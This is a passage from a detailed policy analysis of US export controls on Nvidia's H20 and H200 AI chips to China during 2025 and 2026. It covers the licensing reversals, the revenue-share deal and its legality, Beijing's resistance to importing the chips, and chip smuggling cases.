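The H20 also has more memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes compared to 80. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes, so R1 can run on one standard server of eight H20s, which has 768 gigabytes. A server of eight H100s has 640, so an operator has to connect two of them.

The H100 regains its lead over the H20 when it serves many users at once. Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, got about 22,000 tokens a second from each server of eight H100s running DeepSeek's model. Engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group later reported about 5,700 from eight H20s. The test conditions differed, but not enough to explain a gap of almost four to one. The common claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference therefore holds only when the chips are lightly loaded, which they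 are not in a busy commercial service.

The H20 was also useful for one kind of training. R1 learned from its own attempts at problems, and generating those attempts is inference. A company could do that on H20s and keep its faster chips for updating the model's weights. Reasoning models thus blurred the distinction between training and inference that the 2023 rule relied on.

### The April notice

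The government restricted the H20 by letter, as it had restricted the A100 and H100 in August 2022. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, said the restriction covered the H20 and any other chip that achieved its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to China, to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to companies based in any of them. On April 14 the government told Nvidia that the restriction would last indefinitely.

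The timing surprised people following the matter. On April 9, the day of the first notice, NPR reported that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club.

The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, connected this concern with the H20's fast links to other chips, and reported that the Commerce Department had restricted AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, as well. Since 2022, American rules had defined a supercomputer partly by its speed in 32-bit arithmetic, with a threshold of 200,000 trillion operations a second. An H20 can do about 44 trillion, so it takes around 4,500 of them to reach the threshold:

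200,000 / 44 ≈ 4,500

Chinese companies were buying hundreds of thousands of H20s, so some of them could easily build a cluster of that size. Exporters already needed a license if they knew their chips would go into such a cluster, but the letter removed the need to prove that they knew.

Because the government now restricted memory bandwidth, Nvidia could not make the H20 legal by reducing its arithmetic speed further, the approach it had taken in 2023. According to the *Financial Times*, Intel told Chinese customers that the new bandwidth limit was 1,400 gigabytes a second, about a third of the H20's 4,000. Reuters reported that Nvidia then prepared a weaker chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, again just under the limit.

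### What the ban cost Nvidia

Nvidia warned in April that it might have to take a charge of up to $5.5 billion. It booked $4.5 billion, as Nvidia (2025) reported in May, because it could reuse some of the materials. A charge of this kind covers chips in stock and orders that a company can't cancel. It doesn't measure lost sales, which were higher:

- **February to April 2025:** Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion.
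- **May to July 2025:** it expected to lose about $8 billion.

The lost sales totaled $10.5 billion in less than four months. Nvidia (2025) reported in August that it had sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the second of these quarters, but had sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. AMD, whose business was smaller, reported net charges of about $440 million for 2025, after reversing $360 million of earlier charges in the last quarter.

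Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) also indicates how much the company thought it had lost. Its highest revenue target for executive bonuses was $190 billion for the year ending in January 2026, but the target automatically fell to $160 billion because of the H20 controls. Actual revenue was $215.9 billion. The ban cost Nvidia a great deal of money, but the company still had record sales that year. This weakens the argument that losing sales in China would leave Nvidia short of money for research, at least while demand elsewhere was so high.

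### The reversal and the rare-earth talks

On July 14 Nvidia announced that it was applying for licenses and that the government had assured the company it would grant them. Officials tied the decision to trade. In April, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them, which are used in car motors, aircraft and missiles. China makes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, and some Western carmakers soon had to stop production lines. The two governments agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva in May and settled on terms for resuming magnet shipments in London in June.

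Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the H20, "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". Fortune (2025) reported a similar remark to the broadcaster CNBC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 controls as a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) called this a rare case of national security restrictions becoming part of trade talks.

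These statements are hard to reconcile with the April notice, because the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer was the same in July as in April. Either the administration gave up protection against a real danger in return for magnets, or it had never thought the danger serious. A defender could say that governments often accept a small risk to avoid a larger harm, and that a lasting shortage of magnets would have hurt American defense companies too. That argument holds only if the H20 is a small risk, which depends on what the chip would do for China.

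### The argument for selling

Lutnick made the case most bluntly, saying that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chip, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The argument depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Most AI code is written for CUDA and needs considerable rework before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips. If Chinese engineers keep using Nvidia chips, the models and tools they publish will work best on Nvidia chips everywhere. If they have to switch to Ascends, they will improve Huawei's software instead, and Huawei can then offer a better product in Asia, Africa and the Gulf.

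Huang often said that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China. In May he called export controls a failure, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. He expected the market to be worth about $50 billion a year, a figure Fortune (2025) also cited. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States should not give Huawei this whole market when Nvidia could win much of it with a weakened chip. He argued that Huawei would use the revenue to improve its chips and then compete abroad.

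The argument about revenue depends on Huawei having chips to sell. Kessler, the head of BIS, expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 in 2025. If Chinese buyers wanted many more than that, Huawei would sell its whole output whether or not Nvidia was in the market. Competition from the H20 might have forced Huawei to lower its prices, but it could hardly have reduced the number of chips Huawei sold. Huawei was also not short of money. Its revenue was about $118 billion in 2024, and it spent about a fifth of that on research. Its main problem was that export controls restricted its access to chipmaking machines, and more revenue from Ascend chips would not have changed that.

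The software argument is stronger, because a developer who learned Huawei's tools during the shortage in 2025 might still be using them in 2030, when Huawei might have plenty of chips. But Chinese companies already owned many Nvidia chips and rented more abroad, so a ban on the H20 alone would not have ended their use of CUDA. And Beijing wanted to replace American chips in any case. American sales could slow that effort only to the extent that Chinese companies were free to choose what they bought.

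Huang also weakened the argument himself. When CNN asked in July whether American chips would help China's military, he replied that the military would avoid them because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Chinese banks and cloud companies have the same reason to avoid them. The administration had just shown that the supply was unreliable by banning the H20 without warning and restoring it three months later as part of a trade deal. Washington can use China's dependence as leverage by threatening to stop sales, but each threat gives Chinese customers a reason to rely less on American chips.

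Trump justified the policy differently, calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying China already had an equivalent under another name. If so, selling it would have done little harm, but it also would not have kept anyone from buying Huawei's chips. The policy makes sense only for a chip a little better than China's best and well below America's. In August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a similar principle of limiting exports to chips only slightly better than those China could mass-produce itself, but he didn't think the H20 qualified.

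### The argument against selling

Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick in July that the Commerce Department had been right to ban the H20 and should not retreat. Later that month, 20 former officials and national security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, sent Lutnick a letter calling the reversal a strategic mistake. They argued that the H20 was a powerful inference chip that would speed up China's most advanced AI work and benefit its military, and that sales to China would worsen the US chip shortage. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND had called for a ban on similar grounds months earlier, because they saw the shortage of computing power as the main constraint on companies such as DeepSeek.

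The critics' main claim is that H20s would have supplemented China's domestic chips instead of replacing them. The quantities support this for 2025. AIwire (2025) reported that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC, for a total of at least 900,000. The table compares these with the 200,000 chips that Huawei was likely to produce at most that year, generously assuming that all of them were Ascend 910Cs, which have a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second.

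| | 900,000 H20s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, in H100s | 135,000 | 158,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 1,070,000 | 190,000 |

The H20s would have nearly doubled the arithmetic speed Huawei could add, and provided more than five times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei. That makes the sale significant for training and much more so for running reasoning models. Real services fall somewhere in between, since busy chips depend on both. Even by arithmetic speed, the H20s would have added a lot compared with DeepSeek's entire stock, which SemiAnalysis estimated was equal to about 28,000 H100s.

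The military argument is weaker than it looks. Reuters had reported in 2024, from public tenders, that Chinese military institutes were buying small batches of Nvidia chips after the ban on them, so Huang was wrong to suggest that the military would stay away. But those purchases show that the military could get by with small numbers of chips, which no ban would stop. Selling 900,000 H20s matters militarily if China needs AI on a very large scale, for instance to run thousands of agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems, or if the models its private companies develop pass to the armed forces. The signatories assumed the latter, which is plausible given how closely the Chinese state works with its technology companies, but that argument applies to China's whole AI industry rather than to the H20 specifically.

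The claim about the shortage in the United States holds for new chips but not for those in stock. Each H20 takes about as much silicon as an H100, so an order for 300,000 used factory capacity that could have gone to American customers. The chips in stock had already been made, and few American companies wanted them.

### Fifteen percent

Nvidia still had no licenses in early August. Huang met Trump at the White House on August 6, and the Commerce Department issued the first ones on Friday, August 8, as DW reported. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) wrote that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay 15 percent of their revenue from the H20 and the MI308 in China to secure the licenses. News of the deal came out that weekend.

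Trump confirmed the deal on August 11, the day he extended the tariff truce with China by 90 days. He said he had told Huang "I want you to pay us as a country something" in return for releasing the chip, and that Huang had bargained him down from 20 percent. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that some career staff, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news.

The companies had good reason to agree, since the alternative was to sell nothing. On an H20 that sold for $12,000, the government would take $1,800 and Nvidia would keep $10,200. Nvidia had already written off much of its stock, so nearly all of that would be profit.

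The deal shifted some of the dispute about the H20 to whether the government should charge for export licenses at all. Moolenaar objected to a precedent that would reward the government for licensing technology that improved China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the government should block the chips if they were dangerous and had no reason to charge if they were not. Peter Harrell, who served on Biden's National Security Council, warned that agencies would start approving harmful exports for the money. The economist Derek Scissors compared giving up security for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget.

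Krishnamoorthi's dilemma is slightly too simple, because a government can reasonably tax a mildly harmful activity to discourage it, as many do with tobacco. A charge that rose with a chip's computing power would have made Chinese AI more expensive while still allowing some sales. But nobody in the administration defended the 15 percent this way, and Nvidia had strong financial reasons to absorb the cost, in which case Chinese buyers would have paid the same price as before.

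Harrell's worry about incentives applied more to future deals than to this one. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so even $2 billion from chip sales would cover less than three hours of spending. But Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries. In December Trump took the same approach with the H200, at 25 percent.

### Whether the government could charge it

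The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and neither the president nor Congress can override it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down taxes on the shipping documents and marine insurance of exported goods because they were in effect taxes on exporting. The Court upheld a general tax on company income, even for a company whose business was mainly exporting. The chip deal looks much more like the taxes the Court struck down, since it applied only to particular goods sent to one country.

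The government may still charge exporters a user fee for services, but the fee must roughly match the exporter's use of them, and courts are suspicious of one that rises with the value of the goods. The Supreme Court rejected a harbor charge on exports for this reason in 1998, and critics of the deal soon brought up that ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. A fee of 15 percent of revenue would fail the same test. At $12,000 a chip, the government would collect $1.8 million on a license for 1,000 H20s and $18 million on one for 10,000, although BIS would do about the same work on each.

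The government's best reply is that the Export Clause may not cover the H20, because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship it to China without it entering the United States. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, a lawyer's case against the payments, concedes that some decisions limit the clause to goods leaving American soil and that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The wording favors the government here, since a chip that goes from Taiwan to Shanghai is not obviously "exported from any State". Manufacture abroad is also why Washington had to rely on the foreign direct product rule to control the chip.

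The fee ban in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its powers, applies regardless of geography. Under section 4815(c) of title 50 of the US Code, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. This forbids even a fee that only covers the cost of the paperwork, so AIwire was wrong to suggest that the deal might be lawful under the act if it counted as a regulatory fee.

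To get around the ban, the government would have to show that the payment had no connection with the licenses. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing at BIS under Biden, thought the agency's authority would be "murky" even if the payments were side deals. The Congressional Research Service says no court has interpreted the provision, so the outcome is uncertain. But Trump had described the payment as the price of the release, which directly connects it to the licenses.

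Dong adds an argument that applies wherever the chips come from. Under the Constitution, only Congress can raise general revenue. An agency may recover the cost of a service if Congress lets it, but a president who demands a share of sales to fund the government is imposing a tax, which Congress had not authorized. This argument seems right if the payment was compulsory.

The remaining defense of the deal is that the payment was voluntary. Harrell did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue, because they had "agreed" to the deal, but their agreement does not give the government a power it lacks. A payment required for the licenses would be a fee, so the defense's supporters have to say that Nvidia could have kept its licenses without paying. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not mention the payment, which supports that view. In practice, though, Nvidia would need more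 licenses later, and Trump could refuse them.

Few others had both a reason to sue and a clear right to do so. A plaintiff in an American court must show that the challenged action has injured it and that a ruling would help. Dong lists possible plaintiffs: rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, American AI developers facing better-equipped Chinese competitors, buyers who wait longer for chips, and states such as California that would collect less tax on Nvidia's reduced profits. Most of these injuries come from the licenses, so the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the government would not have granted the licenses without the payment. Trump's remarks support that argument. It would be harder to show much injury from the H20 licenses in particular, since so few chips were sold under them.

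In January 2026, after Trump had announced the H200 terms, two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware. They relied on the ban on license fees, but asked only to see the company's records, not to overturn the arrangement.

### How much, and whether anyone paid

Early estimates of the government's share varied with the sales they assumed. RCR Wireless' *US government to take 15% cut of AI chip sales to China* cited a *New York Times* figure of as much as $2 billion a year, which implies sales of about $13 billion. DW projected sales of more than $25 billion for the two companies. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's August earnings call that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles eased, according to remarks published by VectorShift.

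Actual sales were far lower. Nvidia reported about $60 million in revenue under the August licenses in its annual report. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. Sun (2026) reported that these sales filled orders from early 2025, and that AMD expected another $100 million in the first quarter of 2026.

| Sales | Amount | 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies, projection given by DW | $25 billion | $3.75 billion |
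| Both companies, implied by the *New York Times* figure | $13.3 billion | $2 billion |
| Nvidia, possible sales in one quarter | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million |
| AMD, last quarter of 2025 | $390 million | $58.5 million |
| AMD, expected in early 2026 | $100 million | $15 million |
| Nvidia, all sales under the August 2025 licenses | $60 million | $9 million |

If both companies had paid on everything in the last three rows, the government would have received about $83 million, or 4 percent of the $2 billion a year that the *New York Times* had mentioned.

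There is no public evidence that the government received even the 15 percent. Kress told investors in August 2025 that the government had not issued a regulation requiring the payment, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia's annual report, published the following year, still described the 15 percent as an "expectation" of American officials. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay if it shipped its chips, according to Reuters' *Lisa Su Says AMD Ready to Pay 15% Tax on Exports* (2025). AMD began shipping that month. Yet in 2026 it told investors that there was still no regulation, and that "any request" for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits. This wording suggests that AMD had not paid, although it doesn't rule out a payment.

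The lack of a regulation may have suited everyone involved, since critics had no formal rule to challenge in court and the companies were not formally required to pay. The government had little to collect from Nvidia anyway, because within weeks of the July announcement Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20.

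## August 2025 to November 2026: China's refusal and the H200

On July 31, 2025, a little over two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location. It also said American experts had called Nvidia's technology mature enough to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that building them in would help hackers.

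In August, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. They discouraged companies from using H20s, especially for government work. Nvidia told some of its suppliers to stop work on the H20. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to cancel their orders for the RTX 6000D, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed after the April ban. By November, according to Reuters, the government had barred foreign AI chips from new data centers that received state money.

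The pressure worked. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received American licenses for the H20 but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. She thought H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion were possible in the next quarter, but Nvidia sold about $50 million worth. At $12,000 each, that is about 4,200 chips, compared with the roughly 900,000 Nvidia had in stock or on order in July. VectorShift's summary of the November call attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

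### Why Beijing refused

A genuine security worry would explain the summons and may well explain the ban in state-funded data centers, but it doesn't explain how Beijing treated private companies. Beijing had reason to fear American control, since Washington had already cut off the H20 once and members of Congress were openly proposing to make chips trackable. But nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation, so a backdoor in one would probably exist in the other, and in 2026 the Chinese government let some of the country's largest internet companies import H200s.

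Beijing may also have been bargaining. American officials had described the H20 as their side of a trade for rare-earth magnets. By refusing the chip, China could argue that it had received nothing of value and was still owed a concession. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its Ascend chips. Four months later Trump offered the H200, a much better chip than the H20. If China was holding out for a better chip, the tactic worked, but it is then hard to explain why Beijing restricted the H200 too.

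Support for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers best explains China's refusal. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. For inference, the officials wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese processors, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The H20 is weak at training and competes with Chinese chips at inference, so Beijing had little reason to admit it. The H200 could do work that Chinese chips could not yet do well enough. China's approach was nearly the reverse of the 2023 American rule, which kept training chips out of China but let a good inference chip through.

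Howard Lutnick had talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese officials found the remark insulting and pushed harder against the H20 because of it.

### The H200 decision

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On December 8 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States.

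Allowing the H200 was a much bigger step than allowing the H20. The H200's TPP of 15,800 is about 6.7 times the H20's 2,370 and more than three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800.

The table sets both chips beside Huawei's Ascend 910C, the B200, and the limits that BIS set for H200-class chips in January 2026.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 |
| 2023 threshold | 4,800 | None |
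| Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6.5 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

For training, 10,000 H200s can do as much arithmetic as about 67,000 H20s. For inference, a single user would notice little difference, because the H200 reads its memory only a fifth faster than the H20. But a service handling many requests at once would gain far more.

The administration's arguments for the H20 were harder to apply to the H200. Trump had called the H20 obsolete, and Lutnick had said it was not even America's third-best chip, but the H200 was the best chip Nvidia made outside the Blackwell generation. It was about a quarter faster at arithmetic than Huawei's Ascend 910C and had 50 percent more memory bandwidth. That is fairly close to what John Moolenaar had proposed in August, when he suggested selling China only chips slightly better than its own. But Moolenaar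 was comparing against chips that China could mass-produce, and Huawei made at most 200,000 in 2025.

### The January 2026 terms and the detour through America

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. For chips below the limits in the table, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter had to show that:

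- the chip was already on sale in the United States, and that sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the computing power of the chips it sent to China would come to no more than half of what it had supplied to American customers with the same product;
- the buyer would not put the chips to military use and would check who was using them remotely;
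- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

The supply conditions were meant to address the complaint that selling to China would worsen the American shortage. BIS can easily check the 50% limit from sales records. It can less easily tell whether an order for H200s displaced something else at TSMC, since Nvidia decides what to order. To enforce the ban on military use, BIS relies largely on the buyer's word.

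The laboratory test also helped the government collect its 25 percent. The earlier 15 percent deal faced two legal obstacles, the constitutional ban on taxing exports and the statutory ban on charging for export licenses. An import tariff appears to avoid both. An H200 shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai would not normally pass through the United States, but the tests had to take place there, so every H200 for China had to be imported first. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of chips that included the H200, and exempted those destined for American data centers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route through the United States as a means of collecting the tariff.

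This arrangement is easier to defend than the 15 percent deal, but a court could still regard it as a disguised export tax. If American buyers are exempt, the tariff falls mainly on chips that will leave the country again. The H200s also pass through an American laboratory before they are exported, which weakens the government's best argument in the H20 case, that the Constitution's Export Clause may not cover goods that never enter the United States.

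The tariff also moved some of the risk to Nvidia, because it is due when a chip enters the United States, even if China later blocks delivery to the buyer.

### Approved, stored and delivered

By May 2026, BIS had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies. According to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on November 19, Nvidia and AMD had submitted 21 applications to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and BIS had approved 879,868 of the chips by May 11. These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

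BIS approved about a quarter of what the two companies wanted. Its officials and Nvidia both described the process as careful, and Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year. The Information reported in November 2026 that people inside BIS had come under pressure to approve the licenses faster. Both accounts could be true, since a review can take months and still be rushed at the end. But 879,868 is a large number for a program Nvidia described as having "limited volumes".

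At first, almost none of the chips shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that "very few" H200s and equivalents had shipped under the licenses, and he called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The obstacle was in China, where every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency.

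In August the commission let some H200s through. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved on its H800s, 10,000 H200s could repeat V3's main training run in about 11 days. But the newspaper reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and Beijing wanted most of those kept off the mainland, in places such as Hong Kong.

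By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Running them there would be difficult because, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need about 840 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had by then received about 10,000 chips each, and that small numbers had reached the mainland through intermediaries.

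Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many H200s it sold. In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, they brought in less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) notes. That revenue was $89.0 billion, Nvidia (2026) reported, so H200 sales were below $890 million. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. If each chip cost $25,000, the two quarters together come to at most about 130,000 chips:

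($0.89 billion + $2.4 billion) / $25,000 ≈ 130,000

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | More than 3.4 million |
| BIS approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold, May to October 2026 (estimate) | At most 130,000 |
| Several companies each received on the mainland | About 10,000 |

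The first two rows include AMD's chips. Since 600,000 H200s would have cost around $15 billion, Nvidia cannot have booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales. It had already taken a $400 million charge in the first half of its financial year because China's restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s its American licenses covered.

A 25 percent tariff on the $2.4 billion would raise about $600 million, if the customs value matched the sale price. That is more than seven times what the 15 percent deal could have raised from all the H20s and MI308s the companies sold or expected to sell under it.

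### The halt of November 17

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, amid allegations about personal relationships and a smuggling investigation. Kress, who took over temporarily, told investors on November 17 that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

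Nvidia's forecast of no data-center revenue from China means little by itself, because the company made the same assumption in August for the coming quarter and then sold $2.4 billion worth. Its statement that shipments had stopped was new. Beijing's import limits are one likely cause, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to a warehouse that already held 600,000. Another is American politics. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and BIS had just issued its rule against Chinese remote access. Nvidia was also under investigation over smuggled chips, and might well have preferred to pause its legal sales to China.

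The administration had not publicly asked for a halt. On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, now that BIS had curtailed remote access. By then the H200 was two generations behind, since Nvidia had begun full production of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But its value to China depends on how it compares with Chinese chips, and AsiaOne reported that Chinese alternatives still couldn't match it.

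Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, after Trump intervened. By early December Nvidia had not announced that shipments would resume, so the halt may not have been only a reaction to Huang's absence. Investors in China doubted that he could mediate between China and the United States as he had before, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). State-backed media there renewed their calls for self-reliance. Analysts predicted in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) that the incoming Democratic-led Congress would probably seek tighter controls.

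In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on December 1, Huang again argued that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. He said the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. But by the end of 2026, much of that protection came from Beijing, which had declined to let in most of the hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington had licensed.

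### Dependence or a windfall

Lutnick, Huang and David Sacks had argued in 2025 that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. They assumed Chinese companies could choose what to buy. Those companies plainly wanted Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, worth over $35 billion at list price. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules.

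The increase in H200 prices suggests that Chinese buyers still need Nvidia. A worldwide memory shortage may explain part of it, but companies satisfied with Ascends would hardly pay three times as much for an H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) took the opposite view, saying in its headline that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips had cornered the market.

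Chinese companies remained dependent on Nvidia, mainly because China couldn't make enough good chips of its own. American licenses neither created this dependence nor stopped the Chinese government from trying to end it. Beijing let in some American chips for training and reserved as much inference as it could for Chinese suppliers. This is close to what a government would do if it wanted to use American chips only until it could replace them.

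Huang could answer that the test came too late. By his figures, Nvidia had 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and Beijing might have been less determined to replace it if sales had stayed steady after 2022. That is possible, but China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. The administration also could not offer a steady supply after its reversals over the H20, and the tariff on the H200 gave Chinese officials another reason not to count on one.

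Opponents of chip sales had predicted that they would give China a large gain in computing power, and the potential gain was even larger than opponents had feared in the summer of 2025. The 879,868 chips BIS approved have at least the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. That is more than six times the speed of the 900,000 H20s in dispute that summer, and more than five times the most Huawei could have produced in 2025. Dario Amodei restated the case against sales in July 2026, writing, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

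China received much less, but the amount was not trivial. Even 130,000 H200s would have about 80 percent of the combined arithmetic speed of Huawei's maximum output for 2025, and nearly five times that of DeepSeek's entire stock as SemiAnalysis estimated it. The opponents correctly judged what the chips could do, but they wrongly assumed that China would take as many as it could get.

Their argument still holds in a different form, because Beijing did more than Washington to keep the gain small, and Beijing could change its policy. Together, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have almost four times the computing speed of Huawei's maximum 2025 chip output. If Nvidia resumed sales while the American licenses were still valid, and Beijing approved the imports, the chips could reach mainland China within weeks.

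## Smuggled and rented chips, and the rule of November 2026

Besides buying chips under license, Chinese companies could get American computing power by buying smuggled chips or renting chips that stayed in another country. Smuggling was illegal from the start, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026, and by then it had become a business worth billions of dollars.

### How many chips smugglers moved

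The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organization in Washington. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports of particular deals and sellers. The range is wide because they also had to allow for deals that no reporter had found, which was mostly guesswork.

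If the median estimate is right and most of the chips were about as fast as an H100, the chips smuggled into China in 2024 had a combined arithmetic speed almost 90 percent that of Huawei's maximum output for 2025. If the low end of the range is right, smuggling was only a minor problem.

Later evidence makes the bottom of the range look too low, at least for 2025. In July of that year the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. At roughly $60,000 per chip in a complete black-market server, that is about 17,000 chips. Reuters found around a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, a business that is viable only if there are many chips to repair.

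American prosecutors have since brought several large cases. The schemes generally worked through companies in third countries that posed as the final customer.

| Announced | Allegation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Two people shipped H100s and other chips to China | Tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025, Florida | Four people exported 400 A100s and tried to export newer chips | $3.9 million in payments from China |
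| December 2025, Texas | A network exported or tried to export H100s and H200s | At least $160 million |
| March 2026, New York | Three people sold servers through a Southeast Asian company that passed them on to China | $2.5 billion in sales |

The Justice Department announced the Texas case on December 8, 2025, the day Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. One company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.

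The New York case is more than 15 times as large as the Texas one. The defendants included a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, which prosecutors did not charge. The $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors did not claim to have traced all of it to China. They did allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At $45,000 a chip, a plausible price for one in a complete server, that would be about 11,000 chips:

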